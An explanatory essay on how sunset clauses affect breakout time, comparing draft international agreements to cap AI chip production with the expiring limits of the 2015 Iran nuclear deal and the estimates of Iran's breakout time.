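# Sunset clauses and breakout time in agreements to limit chipmaking

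## What are sunset clauses and breakout time, and what would a chip agreement limit?

A sunset clause is a term in a law, contract or treaty that ends a restriction on a set date unless the parties extend it. Legislatures attach them to emergency powers and temporary taxes. Diplomats have also used them in arms control, as in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, which set end dates for several of its limits. Since 2025, several researchers have drafted agreements that would limit the manufacture of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI systems. If governments adopted one of these drafts with an end date, each member would be freer to expand its chipmaking after that date. A member that did so could then do something dangerous sooner if it abandoned its remaining promises, and how much sooner would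 depend on what the agreement had limited.

Suppose a baker sells her shop and promises the buyer that she will never again sell bread in the town and that she will keep no commercial ovens there for five years. Only the oven promise has a *sunset clause*, because it expires after five years. *Breakout* would be the baker breaking the bread promise, openly or secretly. Her *breakout time* runs from the day she decides to break it until she can bake a stated quantity, say 200 loaves a day. That might take six months if she has to find premises and order ovens. The *breakout margin* is breakout time minus the time others need to detect the breakout and respond. If the buyer needs one month to notice and three more to get a court order, the margin is two months.

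In the sixth year she installs ovens for a wedding-cake business, which breaks no promise because the limit on ovens has expired. But she could now be selling bread within a week, while the buyer still needs four months, so the margin has gone from plus two months to nearly minus four. Her intentions may not have changed. The expiry matters because her promise not to sell bread is still in force. If both promises had lapsed together, selling bread would not be a breakout. An agreement on AI chips would raise the same problem if its limits on chipmaking ended while a ban on dangerous AI training continued.

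*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a simple sunset clause for AI agreements, with a fixed term ending in a conference where the signatories vote on an extension. The paper notes that developers who are sure the vote will fail can spend the last part of the term preparing to expand, so negotiators may have to tighten the limits in advance to compensate.

The end point of breakout time is hard to define for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, before anyone else can stop it. On this definition, breakout time ends when the attempt succeeds. But Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much computing power success would take, so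 that end point can't be dated. An easier end point to use is when a state has a specified amount of computing power outside the agreement's control. This amount is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### From silicon wafer to server

Making an AI chip takes four main steps. The first happens in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines there lay down thin films, print a pattern on them and etch it, repeating the cycle many times until each wafer carries dozens of processors. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers who favour a pause in AI training say that delivering one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes,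 and that ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three of its plants run the process used for most AI chips. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production.

The second step is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The third step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC also dominates this step, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to its packaging technique at comparable scale or yield. The last step is server assembly, in which manufacturers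 fit the packaged chips onto boards and add power supplies, cooling and network links. More companies can do this work, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't list it as a bottleneck.

So a handful of companies could, in principle, tell inspectors where nearly every new AI chip comes from. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can secretly build a fab for leading AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside commercial and legal obstacles. The most important exception for an agreement is China, where, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a domestic supply chain is emerging and already produces some notable AI chips. China would therefore not have to start a breakout from almost nothing, as a state without any AI chip factories would.

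### MIRI's Article VI

No treaty caps chip production, and the only proposed limits on chipmaking are drafts by researchers. Export controls restrict who may buy certain chips and machines, but they don't limit how many chips the world makes. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The industry's own recent calls for restraint concern models rather than chipmaking. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

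Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft is among the most detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, in a monitored facility. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation in a declared facility. Any plant where inspectors could not do this would have to stop producing AI chips until they could.

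Under the article, sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval. Each sale between members of the equipment that makes AI chips needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer diverts the machines or leaves the agreement. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members carry a presumption of denial.

Scher and colleagues explain the difference by how long each lasts. An AI chip typically works for a few years, so a sale adds to a country's computing power only temporarily, while a factory can keep making chips for many years. They particularly worry about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a supply chain while complying with it, and then withdraws. That country would have shortened its breakout time under the agreement's protection without ever violating it.

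Article VI of the draft has a gap. It leaves trade between members in equipment for non-AI advanced chips unrestricted, but an EUV machine that prints processors for phones can also print processors for AI. An inspector can easily tell a finished phone chip from a finished AI chip, as Scher and colleagues note, but the machines are much harder to tell apart. Which machines the draft would restrict depends on an equipment list that it leaves to an unwritten annex.

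Paragraph 7 lets the Executive Council cap the total number of AI chips made each year, to prevent the "accumulation of excess chip production capacity that could enable rapid breakout". The cap should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that a member could use to develop superintelligence after withdrawing. This is weaker than it first sounds, because the Council doesn't have to set a cap and the draft contains no number. The Council also makes these decisions by consensus, and its only members at the start are the United States and China, so either country could block a cap.

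Another problem is that Paragraph 7 is meant to limit spare capacity but limits output instead. A fab that runs at half speed to stay under a yearly ceiling has the same machines and staff as one that runs at full speed. A low ceiling would help by discouraging companies from paying for factories they could not fill, but a government that wanted the spare capacity could pay for it. The draft limits capacity mainly through the Council's control over equipment sales, supported by Article VIII, which restricts research into better chip designs and better ways of making chips.

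Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would ban all production of AI chips. They write that a ban would reduce the risk of diversion, but the world would lose the benefit of using those chips for harmless purposes, and inspectors would still have to watch the factories. If states dismantled the existing chips along with the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, though this estimate is their judgement and they give no calculation for it. They decided against these measures because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough. They accepted a shorter breakout time so that AI could stay in use, and they rely on detection to compensate for the shorter time.

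### Other proposals for capping production

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and verification. Six would track chip production, but only two, MIRI's and a paper Koopmanschap co-wrote, would cap it. Another version of MIRI's text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has no yearly limit, though its Article VI is otherwise nearly identical, with the same monitoring and the same stricter treatment of equipment. That version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence.

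In the second proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), countries or blocs would receive production quotas for high-performance AI chips and divide them among their manufacturers through licences. The proposal is modelled on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and the output targets of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to slow the growth of computing power and give regulators time to evaluate safety, so breakout is not their main concern. Their examples of quota-holders are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They don't include China, and a quota that left China out would do little to limit a Chinese breakout.

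Two other plans would stop production instead of rationing it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, with shutdowns of particular fabs that other states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. They argue that rivals can check that a factory has stopped far more easily than they can check what a data centre is computing. Their case assumes that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and they accept that the plan works less well the later it starts.

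In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, among them William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the newer plan, a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. In Mint, members of the group add controls on advanced lithography machines and expect the older, training-capable chips to leave service as the new ones arrive. Retiring the older chips would shrink the stock of hardware that can train models, which a simple cap on output cannot do. The plan would also keep the factories running, so a government that wanted to leave the agreement would need different chip designs but would already have the fabs, the EUV machines and the packaging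 lines.

### Output caps, tool caps and construction bans

These proposals mix three kinds of limit, and each would leave a state in a different position on the morning after it expired.

An *output cap* limits the chips made per year. If the cap counted chips rather than H100-equivalents, the computing power made each year could still grow as chips got faster. When an output cap ends, the factories are already running. If the cap had kept machines idle, the owners can start more wafers and raise output almost at once, delayed only by the time wafers take to get through the production line.

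A *tool cap* limits the number of machines installed. EUV machines are the obvious ones to count because only ASML sells them. After the cap expires, a chipmaker still has to order machines, wait in the same queue as every other chipmaker, install the machines and tune them until they produce working chips. Chip output rises later than it would after an output cap expires, but the increase lasts as long as the machines do.

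A *construction ban* forbids new fabs. Once it ends, a company must put up a building before it can install machines, so this limit takes the longest to undo. A construction ban alone would not stop the owner of an existing fab from adding machines or switching lines from phone chips to AI chips. None of the drafts contains treaty language for a construction ban. Barnett and colleagues come closest, by including surveillance to detect new fabs in their moratorium.

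They also give preliminary estimates of how ready each verification method is. Watching for new fabs and confirming that a fab has shut down get the highest grade, while controlling equipment and inspecting fabs to count their output get the middle one. If those grades are right, a ban on construction is easier to verify than a cap on output, as well as slower to reverse.

All three apply only to new chips, not to those that already exist. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten put the existing stock at 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. A state that broke out could seize any of those chips within its borders on the first day, and its factories would then add to them.

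The order in which the limits end therefore matters as much as the dates. If an agreement lifted its construction ban and tool cap but kept its cap on output, members could lawfully build fabs, fill them with EUV machines and run them slowly. Yearly production figures would look the same as before, but breakout time would have fallen to however long it takes to bring those machines to full production.

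## What did the Iran nuclear deal limit, and for how long?

The JCPOA's negotiators also had to choose the order in which its limits would end. They set separate end dates for the limits on the centrifuges Iran could run, the enriched uranium it could keep, and the more advanced centrifuges it could develop. Iran's promise never to seek a nuclear weapon had no end date.

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station, which needs a low share of that isotope, or material for a bomb, which needs a high one. In 2015 Iran relied on the IR-1, an early model that the Arms Control Association, in *Understanding the JCPOA*, calls inefficient and crash-prone. Iran was also developing faster models, including the IR-2m, IR-4, IR-6 and IR-8.

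The main limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) are below. Their durations run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016. By then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had verified Iran's first round of cuts.

| What the deal limited | Level | Duration | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges | Only for permitted research; then up to 200 of each model a year, without rotors until year 10 | 8 years | January 2024 |
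| Testing of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges | Small groups; then up to 30 of each model | 8.5 years | July 2024 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of them IR-1s | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Places where Iran could enrich | Natanz only, with none at the Fordow site | 15 years | January 2031 |
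| Reprocessing of spent fuel, which yields plutonium | None | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | Surveillance of key parts and the machines that make them | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | All that Iran produced or obtained | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Nuclear weapons, and listed kinds of work on their design | Banned | Permanent | None |

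The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* gives the same dates, except that it puts the start of IR-6 and IR-8 manufacture six months later than the text does.

Some of the monitoring would also have been permanent. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors short-notice access to more sites, and after eight years to ask its parliament to ratify it. Once ratified, the protocol would have had no end date, so inspectors could have kept looking for a breakout after the limits on Iran's capacity ended. However, their right to daily access at Natanz lasted only 15 years.

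The parties intended these limits to end. They wrote that the early restrictions would give way to "a gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial nuclear programme. After year 10 Iran could have expanded its enrichment without breaking any promise.

The deal collapsed before its main limits expired. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began breaching the limits in July 2019. Every published estimate for year 11 or later is therefore an untested forecast that assumes both sides kept to the deal.

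### From two or three months to a year

In the debate over Iran, breakout time meant the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kg. It did not include the time needed to make the uranium into a weapon and fit it to a missile, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* puts at several months or longer. The Association also thinks Iran is very unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb, and more likely to try a secret plant than rapid enrichment at its declared sites. The one-bomb figure was therefore useful mainly for comparing sets of limits, and was a poor guide to when Iran would have a usable weapon.

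Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state runs, how fast each one works and how much partly enriched uranium it already has. Enrichment capacity is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the speed of each, and doubling it halves the time if the starting stock is the same. A larger stock shortens the time because the state has already done much of the work.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* shows how a larger uranium stockpile reduces the number of centrifuges needed for a given breakout time. It starts from the US government's judgement that 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium meant a breakout time of 12 months. To shorten that to four weeks, Iran would need about 65,000 IR-1s with the same 300 kg, but only around 30,000 with about 1,800 kg.

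Before the deal, US officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. In July 2015, Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, about 10,200 of them enriching uranium. Its stock of low-enriched uranium was about 10,000 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). The deal halved the number of working centrifuges and cut the stock by 97 percent, and the estimated breakout time rose to about a year.

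Halving the number of centrifuges would by itself have doubled breakout time to between four and six months. Most of the remaining gain must have come from the smaller stock of enriched uranium. This matters for the later years because the limit on centrifuge numbers was due to end in year 10 and the limit on the stock in year 15.

The 300 kg limit was also looser than it looks, because it excluded uranium inside finished reactor fuel. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* warns that Iran could extract this uranium and so have more than 300 kg available for a breakout. The Arms Control Association says that the extraction is difficult and that inspectors would quickly notice it.

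### Why the estimates for later years differ

President Obama discussed the deal's later years in two interviews with the American broadcaster NPR. He gave the first in April, three months before negotiators finished the text (transcript in NPR, 2015), and the second in August (relevant exchange quoted in TheBlaze, 2015). The Arms Control Association and the Bipartisan Policy Center made their own estimates from the deal's published terms.

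In July 2016, the Associated Press (AP) obtained Iran's confidential long-term enrichment plan. CBS News published the AP's report as *Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that had also seen the plan, quoted it at length in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

| Estimate | Years 1–10 | Year 13 | Later years |
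|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, April 2015 | At least a year | "Almost down to zero" in years 13–15 | No figure |
| Obama, August 2015 | No figure | No figure | "A matter of months" after year 15 |
| Arms Control Association | Over 12 months | Over 12 months | Longer than 2–3 months in years 14–15 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | 12 months | About 10 weeks | Under 3 weeks in year 16 |
| AP, July 2016 | 12 months | 6 months or less | No figure |
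| Institute for Science and International Security | 12 months, or 7 if Iran reinstalled stored IR-2m machines | 4 months (6 before it saw the plan) | No figure |

Accounts differ most on year 13. The Arms Control Association expected Iran's capacity to stay level in years 11 to 13, because Iran would have to retire an equivalent number of IR-1s for each advanced machine it switched on. But the published limit of 5,060 centrifuges lasted only ten years. For later years, the text referred to the enrichment plan, which the parties had approved but kept confidential.

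Under the plan, Iran would start year 11 with the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s and add to it at a roughly steady rate, so that 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines were running by the end of year 13. By the Institute's figures, those machines would have about two and a half times the original capacity. The leaked plan is probably genuine, in which case the Association was wrong about these years. A second diplomat confirmed the plan to the AP, and an official who had seen the same document confirmed the passages that the Institute published. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Iran responded by asking the IAEA to review how it protects sensitive information, which Iran would have been unlikely to do if the plan were a forgery.

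The State Department disputed the AP's estimate but did not deny that breakout time would fall. A spokesman said that breakout time "does not go off a cliff" and would not halve by year 11, partly because the 300 kg limit would still apply. He was right about year 11, when the expansion would only have begun. But the AP's arithmetic is hard to dispute for the end of year 13. The 12-month estimate already assumed a stock of 300 kg, so more than doubling enrichment capacity while keeping that stock would cut breakout time to less than six months. The stock limit would only keep it from falling to weeks.

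The plan also gave Iran an incentive to develop more efficient machines. The higher a new machine's measured efficiency, the fewer Iran could install, but the limit never fell below 2,500, however efficient the machines were. The Institute calculated that a modest improvement in efficiency would take Iran to about three times its original capacity.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate of ten weeks for year 13 is too short for a different reason. The Center hadn't seen the plan, so it had to guess which machines Iran would install. It assumed that Iran would build 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year from year 8, and that an IR-6 was five times as fast as an IR-1 and an IR-8 was 17 times as fast. Each year's production would then add the equivalent of 4,400 IR-1s. If all of those machines were running by year 13, breakout would take roughly ten weeks. But the plan would by then allow Iran to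 run only one full-scale test group of each model, up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s. The Institute's estimate of four months is better for that year because it is based on the machines the plan allowed.

No such plan exists for year 16 to check the Center's figure of under three weeks, which depends heavily on the IR-8. Iranian officials claimed that the IR-8 worked 17 times as fast as an IR-1. The Arms Control Association noted that Iran had not yet tested the IR-8 with uranium, and that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz doubted Iran would have advanced machines ready in ten years. If the IR-8 had failed altogether and Iran had built only the 200 IR-6s a year, the Center's method would give a breakout time of about nine weeks.

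But the Center may also have assumed too few machines. According to Jahn's *Document Shows Less Limits on Iran Nuke Work* (2016), Moniz told the AP that Iran could install any number of advanced centrifuges after year 13. The Institute read the terms more narrowly and thought the limits on making IR-6s and IR-8s would last until year 15, while those on the IR-2m and IR-4 would end in year 13. On either reading, Iran could have expanded with models it already knew how to build. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, also a response to the leak, put the eventual breakout time at a few weeks or less.

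Obama's April remark put breakout times of "almost down to zero" in years 13 to 15, which was too early, because Iran would still have had to keep its stock below 300 kg in those years. Breakout times could shrink that far after the stock limit expired at the end of year 15. According to the Center, Iran could reach a four-week breakout in year 16. If the limit had never ended, Iran would have needed until year 22 to build enough centrifuges for that.

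His August answer got the timing right but gave a longer breakout time. He said that after year 15, breakout time would return to roughly its 2015 level. He added that theoretical breakout times differ from practical ones, because a country also has to test a weapon, make it small enough and mount it on a missile. The Center counted only the time until Iran had the uranium, so he was partly answering a different question.

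How much these reductions matter depends on how long other states need to respond. The Center treated a breakout time of four weeks as the danger line because it took the deal's dispute process to last 30 days. Under the deal's text, however, a complaint could spend 35 days with the Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal, and its associated panels, then another 30 days at the UN Security Council before sanctions returned. For a response through sanctions, the danger line was therefore about nine weeks, which Iran would have reached earlier than four. A military response would not have had to wait for either body.

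### Stored machines and continuing research

Breakout time could have fallen this fast partly because Iran kept its surplus centrifuges. It had more than 19,000, and the deal left 6,104 installed, including about 1,040 at Fordow that were not allowed to enrich uranium. The other 13,000 or so went into storage at Natanz, along with the pipework that had connected them. Iran could remove machines from storage only to replace broken ones, and IAEA inspectors could monitor the store continuously for 15 years.

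The Arms Control Association considered this storage arrangement one of the deal's strengths. Electronic seals would alert the IAEA to any tampering, and Iran would have to reinstall the pipework it had removed before it could run the centrifuges again. The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that the machines were only feet away from where Iran would reinstall them. Both points are fair. The seals increased the breakout margin by helping others detect a breakout sooner, but keeping the machines nearby reduced it because Iran would need less time to complete one.

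The 12-month breakout estimate depended on Iran leaving its IR-2m centrifuges, about 1,000 of its best machines, in storage during a breakout. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran would probably use them. With those machines in use, it estimated, breakout time would already have been seven months when the deal began, even if Iran complied fully until the day it broke out. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies noted that Iranian officials said in 2016 they were ready to reinstall dismantled centrifuges quickly if the other parties broke their commitments.

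The stored centrifuges would also have helped Iran expand enrichment lawfully, because it would not have had to build those machines. Under the leaked plan, Iran would begin taking IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges out of storage in year 11 and using them to enrich uranium. It already had about 1,300 of these, more than a third of the most it planned to run by the end of year 13.

The deal was stricter about plutonium, the other material for a bomb. Iran had to remove the core of its unfinished Arak reactor and fill the openings with concrete, so that the core, unlike equipment put in storage, could not be used again. The replacement reactor would produce very little weapons-grade plutonium, and the Arms Control Association estimated that converting it back to the old type would take more than 18 months.

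Iran continued centrifuge research throughout the deal. For the first eight and a half years, it could test the IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges only in small groups and could not keep the uranium these machines enriched. The Institute judged that these rules slowed the work but still allowed progress in key areas. At the end of year 8, Iran could begin expanding its centrifuge factories and making up to 400 incomplete machines a year, two years before it could use any of them for production. The Bipartisan Policy Center called this a "surge capacity" that would be ready when the ten-year limit ended.

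The limit on working centrifuges lasted ten years, but Iran could begin preparing to exceed it in year 8, using designs it had been testing since the deal began. A cap on chipmaking tools would have the same weakness if members could develop and stockpile the next generation of machines while the cap was in force.

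## Was the criticism of the Iran deal's end dates right?

Critics of the JCPOA argued that Iran could get within weeks of having enough uranium for a bomb without breaking the deal. It would comply for 15 years while benefiting from sanctions relief and improving its centrifuges, and then build as large an enrichment programme as it liked. The critics were right about the years after 2031, but some of them exaggerated how much Iran could do before then, and those who wanted permanent limits never showed that Iran would have accepted them.

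### Comply, wait and expand

The critics' legal point was more important than their point about a short breakout time, because Iran's breakout time was already two to three months before the deal. Until the deal took effect, Security Council resolutions ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, so other governments could treat every centrifuge it ran as a violation. The deal replaced those resolutions with temporary limits. If Iran had installed tens of thousands of advanced centrifuges in 2032, other governments would have had to persuade their allies to give up years of trade over something the deal allowed.

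The *Scorecard for the Final Deal with Iran*, written in 2015 by a task force at JINSA, a Washington think tank, warns that the deal would "essentially legitimize Iran as a threshold nuclear state after the sunset". A threshold state could build a bomb quickly but has not done so. The scorecard also notes that Iran could prepare for the end dates without changing its breakout time, by adding to its stock of natural uranium and building more plants to process it. Iran would then have the raw material for a much larger programme as soon as the limits ended.

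JINSA was less accurate about the middle years. It thought Iran could install about 50,000 centrifuges, including advanced models, at Natanz after year 10. The leaked enrichment plan allowed at most 3,500 advanced machines by the end of year 13, though JINSA could not have known this in 2015.

The critics disagreed about how long the limits should have lasted. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that nearly all the restrictions would expire in about a decade. He wanted their end tied to Iran's conduct rather than to a later date. They should stay, he argued, until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, its support for terrorism and its threats to destroy Israel. JINSA took a similar view and asked what could justify letting the limits expire without proof that Iran had changed.

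David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, told the Senate seven months before negotiators finished the deal that its limits should last about 20 years (*Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, 2014). He argued that Iran had deceived the IAEA for two decades, so the limits should last until there was little risk of its seeking nuclear weapons.

The final deal came close to Albright's terms on capacity. He calculated that for a 12-month breakout time, Iran would have to cut back to between 4,000 and 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges, provided that its stock of enriched uranium was also small. The deal allowed 5,060. But its limit on centrifuges was ten years shorter than he wanted, and its limit on the stock was five years shorter. Albright said that a breakout time of six months could be adequate under certain conditions. By his Institute's later estimate,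 Iran's breakout time would have been below six months by the end of year 13.

Rex Tillerson, President Trump's first secretary of state, called the sunset clause a "very concerning shortcoming" but did not say in that remark how long the limits should last. Trump demanded in January 2018 that the main limits never expire.

### How well do the replies hold up?

Critics could consistently complain both that the Iran deal was bad and that it would end. Iran received most of its sanctions relief near the start and expected to keep it after 2031, so the earlier the limits ended, the less the other side got in return. Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, answered Trump and Tillerson with an old joke about two women at a resort. One complains that the food is terrible, and the other agrees and adds that the portions are small. Lewis implied that if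 the deal was so bad, its critics should have been glad that it would end.

Lewis's more serious point was that the deal had no single end date. Iran's promise to do no research towards a nuclear weapon was permanent. So were the Additional Protocol and an IAEA rule known as modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear site as soon as it decides to build one. JINSA claimed that after the sunset there would be no clear mechanism to hold Iran to its obligations, but its own scorecard lists both inspection commitments as permanent.

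Permanent inspections would have helped other states detect a breakout, but they would not have slowed it down. Suppose inspectors had noticed a breakout in 2032 on its first day. The deal's procedures allowed about nine weeks for restoring sanctions, so with a breakout time of three weeks, sanctions would have returned about six weeks after the breakout was complete. Albright had warned the Senate in 2014 that if the breakout time is short, military intervention is the only response available.

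Inspections would have been more useful against a secret plant than at declared sites, so their value depended on which route Iran would take, and experts disagreed about that. The Arms Control Association thought a secret plant more likely than rapid enrichment at declared sites. Albright thought Iran had learned from the exposure of its hidden plant at Fordow, which had damaged its relations with Russia and made it easier for other states to impose sanctions. He expected Iran to build up its declared sites, which it could defend as civilian, and to choose a route to the bomb later. In that case inspectors would mostly have been watching a lawful expansion. Albright's prediction fits the criticism of the end dates better, because the declared route would have been both legal and fast once the limits expired.

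Some defenders of the deal expected a later government to negotiate an extension, but that government would have been in a weak bargaining position. JINSA argued that the powers would lose most of their leverage once they lifted sanctions, and by 2030 Iran would have been close to being allowed the expansion it had waited 15 years for. Two attempts at longer limits failed. When Trump demanded permanent ones in 2018, Iran refused to reopen the deal. President Biden's administration later said it wanted a "longer and stronger" agreement, but it could not restore even the original one. Neither attempt is a fair test of whether an extension could have been negotiated, because Trump offered Iran only the relief it already had, and Biden was negotiating after the United States had left the deal.

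Lewis suggested an easier kind of extension. He wanted the IAEA to adopt the JCPOA's new monitoring methods in its agreements with every country, so that the methods would still apply to Iran when the deal stopped treating it as a special case. This could have prolonged the monitoring of centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, but it would not have prolonged the limits on how many centrifuges Iran ran or how much uranium it kept, which determine breakout time.

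The deal's defenders were probably right that Iran would not have agreed to permanent limits on the size of its enrichment programme. The permanent terms it did accept in 2015 covered weapons work and inspections. Iran took the same position in 2026 under far more pressure. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reported that American negotiators insisted in February on a deal with no expiry. Iran rejected permanent limits and offered to pause enrichment for some years. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked. Iran may have been more stubborn than in 2015 because it had since seen Washington abandon one agreement. But if it refused permanent limits with American forces gathering nearby, it probably would not have accepted them in 2015 for sanctions relief alone.

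This is a better answer to Netanyahu and Trump than to Albright, who never asked for permanent limits. Iran agreed to 20 years of monitoring for its centrifuge production and 25 years for its uranium ore, so terms of that length were evidently negotiable for some things. It is unknown whether Iran would have accepted 20-year limits on the centrifuges themselves.

The best argument for the deal was that delay has value in itself. At the end of year 13, Iran would still have been further from a bomb than before the deal, with a breakout time of about four months. The Arms Control Association expected that to remain true through year 15. The critics' worst case began only in year 16, and it should be compared with where Iran would have been by then without a deal. Under sanctions, Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to more than 19,000 in 2015. At a similar pace, its breakout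 time would have fallen to weeks long before 2031.

Iran could still have improved its centrifuges during the years of delay, which is why Albright had wanted Iran's research programme to be minimal. But without a deal, Iran would also have developed those machines, with no limit on how many it ran. So the end dates were a weakness in the deal, but not a good reason to prefer no deal.

### From the US withdrawal to snapback

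The deal never reached the years that worried its critics. Trump announced the US withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and gave the sunset provisions as one of his reasons. Iran was complying at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, while renewed American sanctions cut its oil exports.

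In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300 kg limit on its uranium stock, and then the 3.67 percent limit on enrichment. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which was supposed to become permanent, and in April it began enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

Trump objected that the deal's limits would end too soon, and after he left the deal they began to fail in 2019. American estimates of Iran's breakout time fell from about a year under the deal to about 12 days in February 2023. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated it at one or two weeks. The Bipartisan Policy Center had expected breakout time to fall below three weeks only in year 16 of the deal, which would have begun in January 2031. The deal's collapse brought Iran to that point about eight years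 early.

These years show how quickly a breakout margin can disappear when an agreement fails, but not what would have happened if the limits had expired on schedule. Iran broke the limits openly to put pressure on governments that had restored sanctions or failed to protect it from them. If the deal had lasted until 2031, Iran would have had sanctions relief to protect, a lawful way to expand its enrichment program, and perhaps no reason to enrich to 60 percent, a level with almost no civilian use. Its stock of 60 percent uranium accounts for much of the fall in breakout time. Inspectors would also have had the access they began to lose in 2021. This suggests that the expansion would have been slower and more visible, though Iran would have had more money to pay for it.

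The deal's collapse helped settle whether Iran could have advanced centrifuges ready within ten years. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz doubted it in 2015. By early 2025 Iran was enriching uranium with thousands of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 machines. The critics were right to take these machines seriously, although Iran might have needed longer if it had kept to the deal's research limits, which it abandoned in 2019. The most alarming estimate for year 16 depended on the IR-8, which never went into large-scale use.

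Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In May, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had judged that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week, but that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons. Albright had expected a short breakout time to leave force as the only way to respond to a breakout, but Israel and the United States attacked before American intelligence had seen one. A lawful programme with an equally short breakout time in 2032 might have provoked the same attack.

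The strikes stopped Iran's enrichment to near weapons grade, but the Arms Control Association notes that key materials and technologies survived. Axios' *U.S. considers $20 billion cash-for-uranium deal with Iran* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 kg of enriched uranium is buried in underground sites, including 450 kg enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's measure of about 42 kg per bomb, the 450 kg would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It is hard to estimate how long this would take, because Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since the 2025 war and nobody outside the country can check what equipment still works.

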